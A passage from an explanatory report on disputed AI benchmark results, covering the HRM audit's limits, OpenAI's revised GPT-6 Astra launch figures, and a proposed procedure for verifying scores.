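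The audit has limitations. The standard network had as many parameters as HRM but used less computation, so the comparison changed both the architecture and the amount of computation. Schürholt also didn't have time to train HRM on one puzzle at a time, which would have shown how much it learned from one puzzle about another. And he works at Ndea, an AI company founded by Chollet and Mike Knoop, who also founded ARC Prize, so he wasn't entirely detached from the competition between research approaches.

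Other researchers could check the work because ARC Prize published its code. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two further studies agreeing that HRM's two-module design isn't the main reason for its performance. Outsiders have also examined a related system, the Tiny Recursive Model. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the saved copy of the model from its ARC Prize verification to separate the effect of its design from the effects of extra computation and knowledge of particular tasks.

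### The changing figures in the GPT-6 launch post

OpenAI published its post on GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that results on five benchmarks had changed. Some of them changed again afterwards:

| Benchmark | Model | First copy | Changed to | Later version |
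|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, recent vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
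| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Fable 5.1's mathematics score also stood at 83% for a time, on its way back up.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They pointed out that this takes little time and helps with marketing. TNW thought the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. OpenAI also damaged its credibility by blaming the delay first on a software bug and then on an internet outage, before saying that it couldn't disclose the reason. It did say that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

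OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because all of these are often still changing in the last days before a launch.

The figures fit the innocent explanation fairly well. Of the five initial changes, three favored Astra and two favored its rivals or predecessor. OpenAI later reversed the two that had helped Astra most. The only changes that lasted were 0.2 points for Astra and between 1.5 and 1.9 points for two of Anthropic's models. But many people first read the post while the more flattering numbers were online, and not all of them will have seen the reversal.

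The mathematics scores are based on only 41 problems. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% means it got 32 answers right instead of 36, and Sol got 33 instead of 34. Two honest runs of the same model could differ by that much. But if several such runs exist, whoever chooses which one to report can choose how far behind a rival appears.

OpenAI gave two explanations of Sol's ExploitBench result, and they support different scores. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which favours using 5.5%. In a footnote to the later post, it instead attributed the 5.5% to a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, which favours using 11.5%. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's result using the lower score and a little over three times using the higher one.

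Before the launch, OpenAI had also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published post. Both numbers match runs that ARC Prize made with the Provider Adapter, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at high. OpenAI probably switched from the run with the most effort to the run with the best score, in line with its note about reporting the maximum score.

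The hallucination rate is the hardest change to judge. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's technical report on the model didn't give the number of test items. Rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean about ten errors and five on a 240-item test, a difference that could easily be luck, but 210 and 100 on a 5,000-item test, which would be hard to attribute to luck. Chen suggests companies state what has changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI did this in a footnote for ExploitBench, but not for the hallucination rate.

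### A procedure for settling disputes

The most successful parts of these investigations suggest a common procedure:

1. Preserve the exact system, including the model version, harness, prompt and settings. Nobody could do this for o3-preview, which is why both arguments about it remain partly open.
2. Rerun it on hidden items. This separated HRM's real performance from any overfitting to the public tasks.
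3. Change one factor at a time. ARC Prize did so when it ran Astra in two harnesses, as did Schürholt in most of his ablations.
4. Publish the logs, including failed and incomplete runs. Readers can then calculate a range, as with Grok 4's missing answers.
5. Correct the record visibly, with a date and a reason. Epoch AI keeps a public changelog and left the old version of FrontierMath online when it released the corrected one.

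The procedure can fail at the first step if a company withdraws a model or never releases it. If the successor is retested instead, the company can truthfully reply that its original claim was about a different system. Companies could avoid this by keeping old versions available to the benchmark's organiser for, say, a year after announcing a score. That would cost them money and reduce their secrecy, and a version withdrawn for safety reasons might have to stay offline.

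An organiser can't publish logs from hidden items without exposing the items, and companies rarely let outsiders read a model's private reasoning. A trusted outsider can examine this evidence instead. Glazer, for example, read the reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini and reported that the model used its extra time to catch its own mistakes. Readers then have to trust him instead of OpenAI, which helps only if they consider him more independent.

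Organisers can also publish a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code calculated from the files. Any edit to the files would change the code. Once organisers retire the hidden items, they can release the logs so that anyone can check them against the code. A match shows that nobody edited the logs after the organisers published the fingerprint, but not that the logs were complete or accurate.

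Many results are too expensive to rerun. Repeating o3-preview's 87.5% result would cost $456,000 at the latest assumed price, while ARC Prize's full run of HRM on ARC-AGI-1 cost $148.50. Small open systems therefore get much more thorough audits than the large commercial systems whose scores attract the most attention.

Outsiders can't find out how a company used a benchmark privately by rerunning it. Epoch AI can repeatedly test OpenAI's models on held-out problems, but it would need OpenAI's own records to learn whether the company's researchers used the other problems to decide which version of a model to develop.
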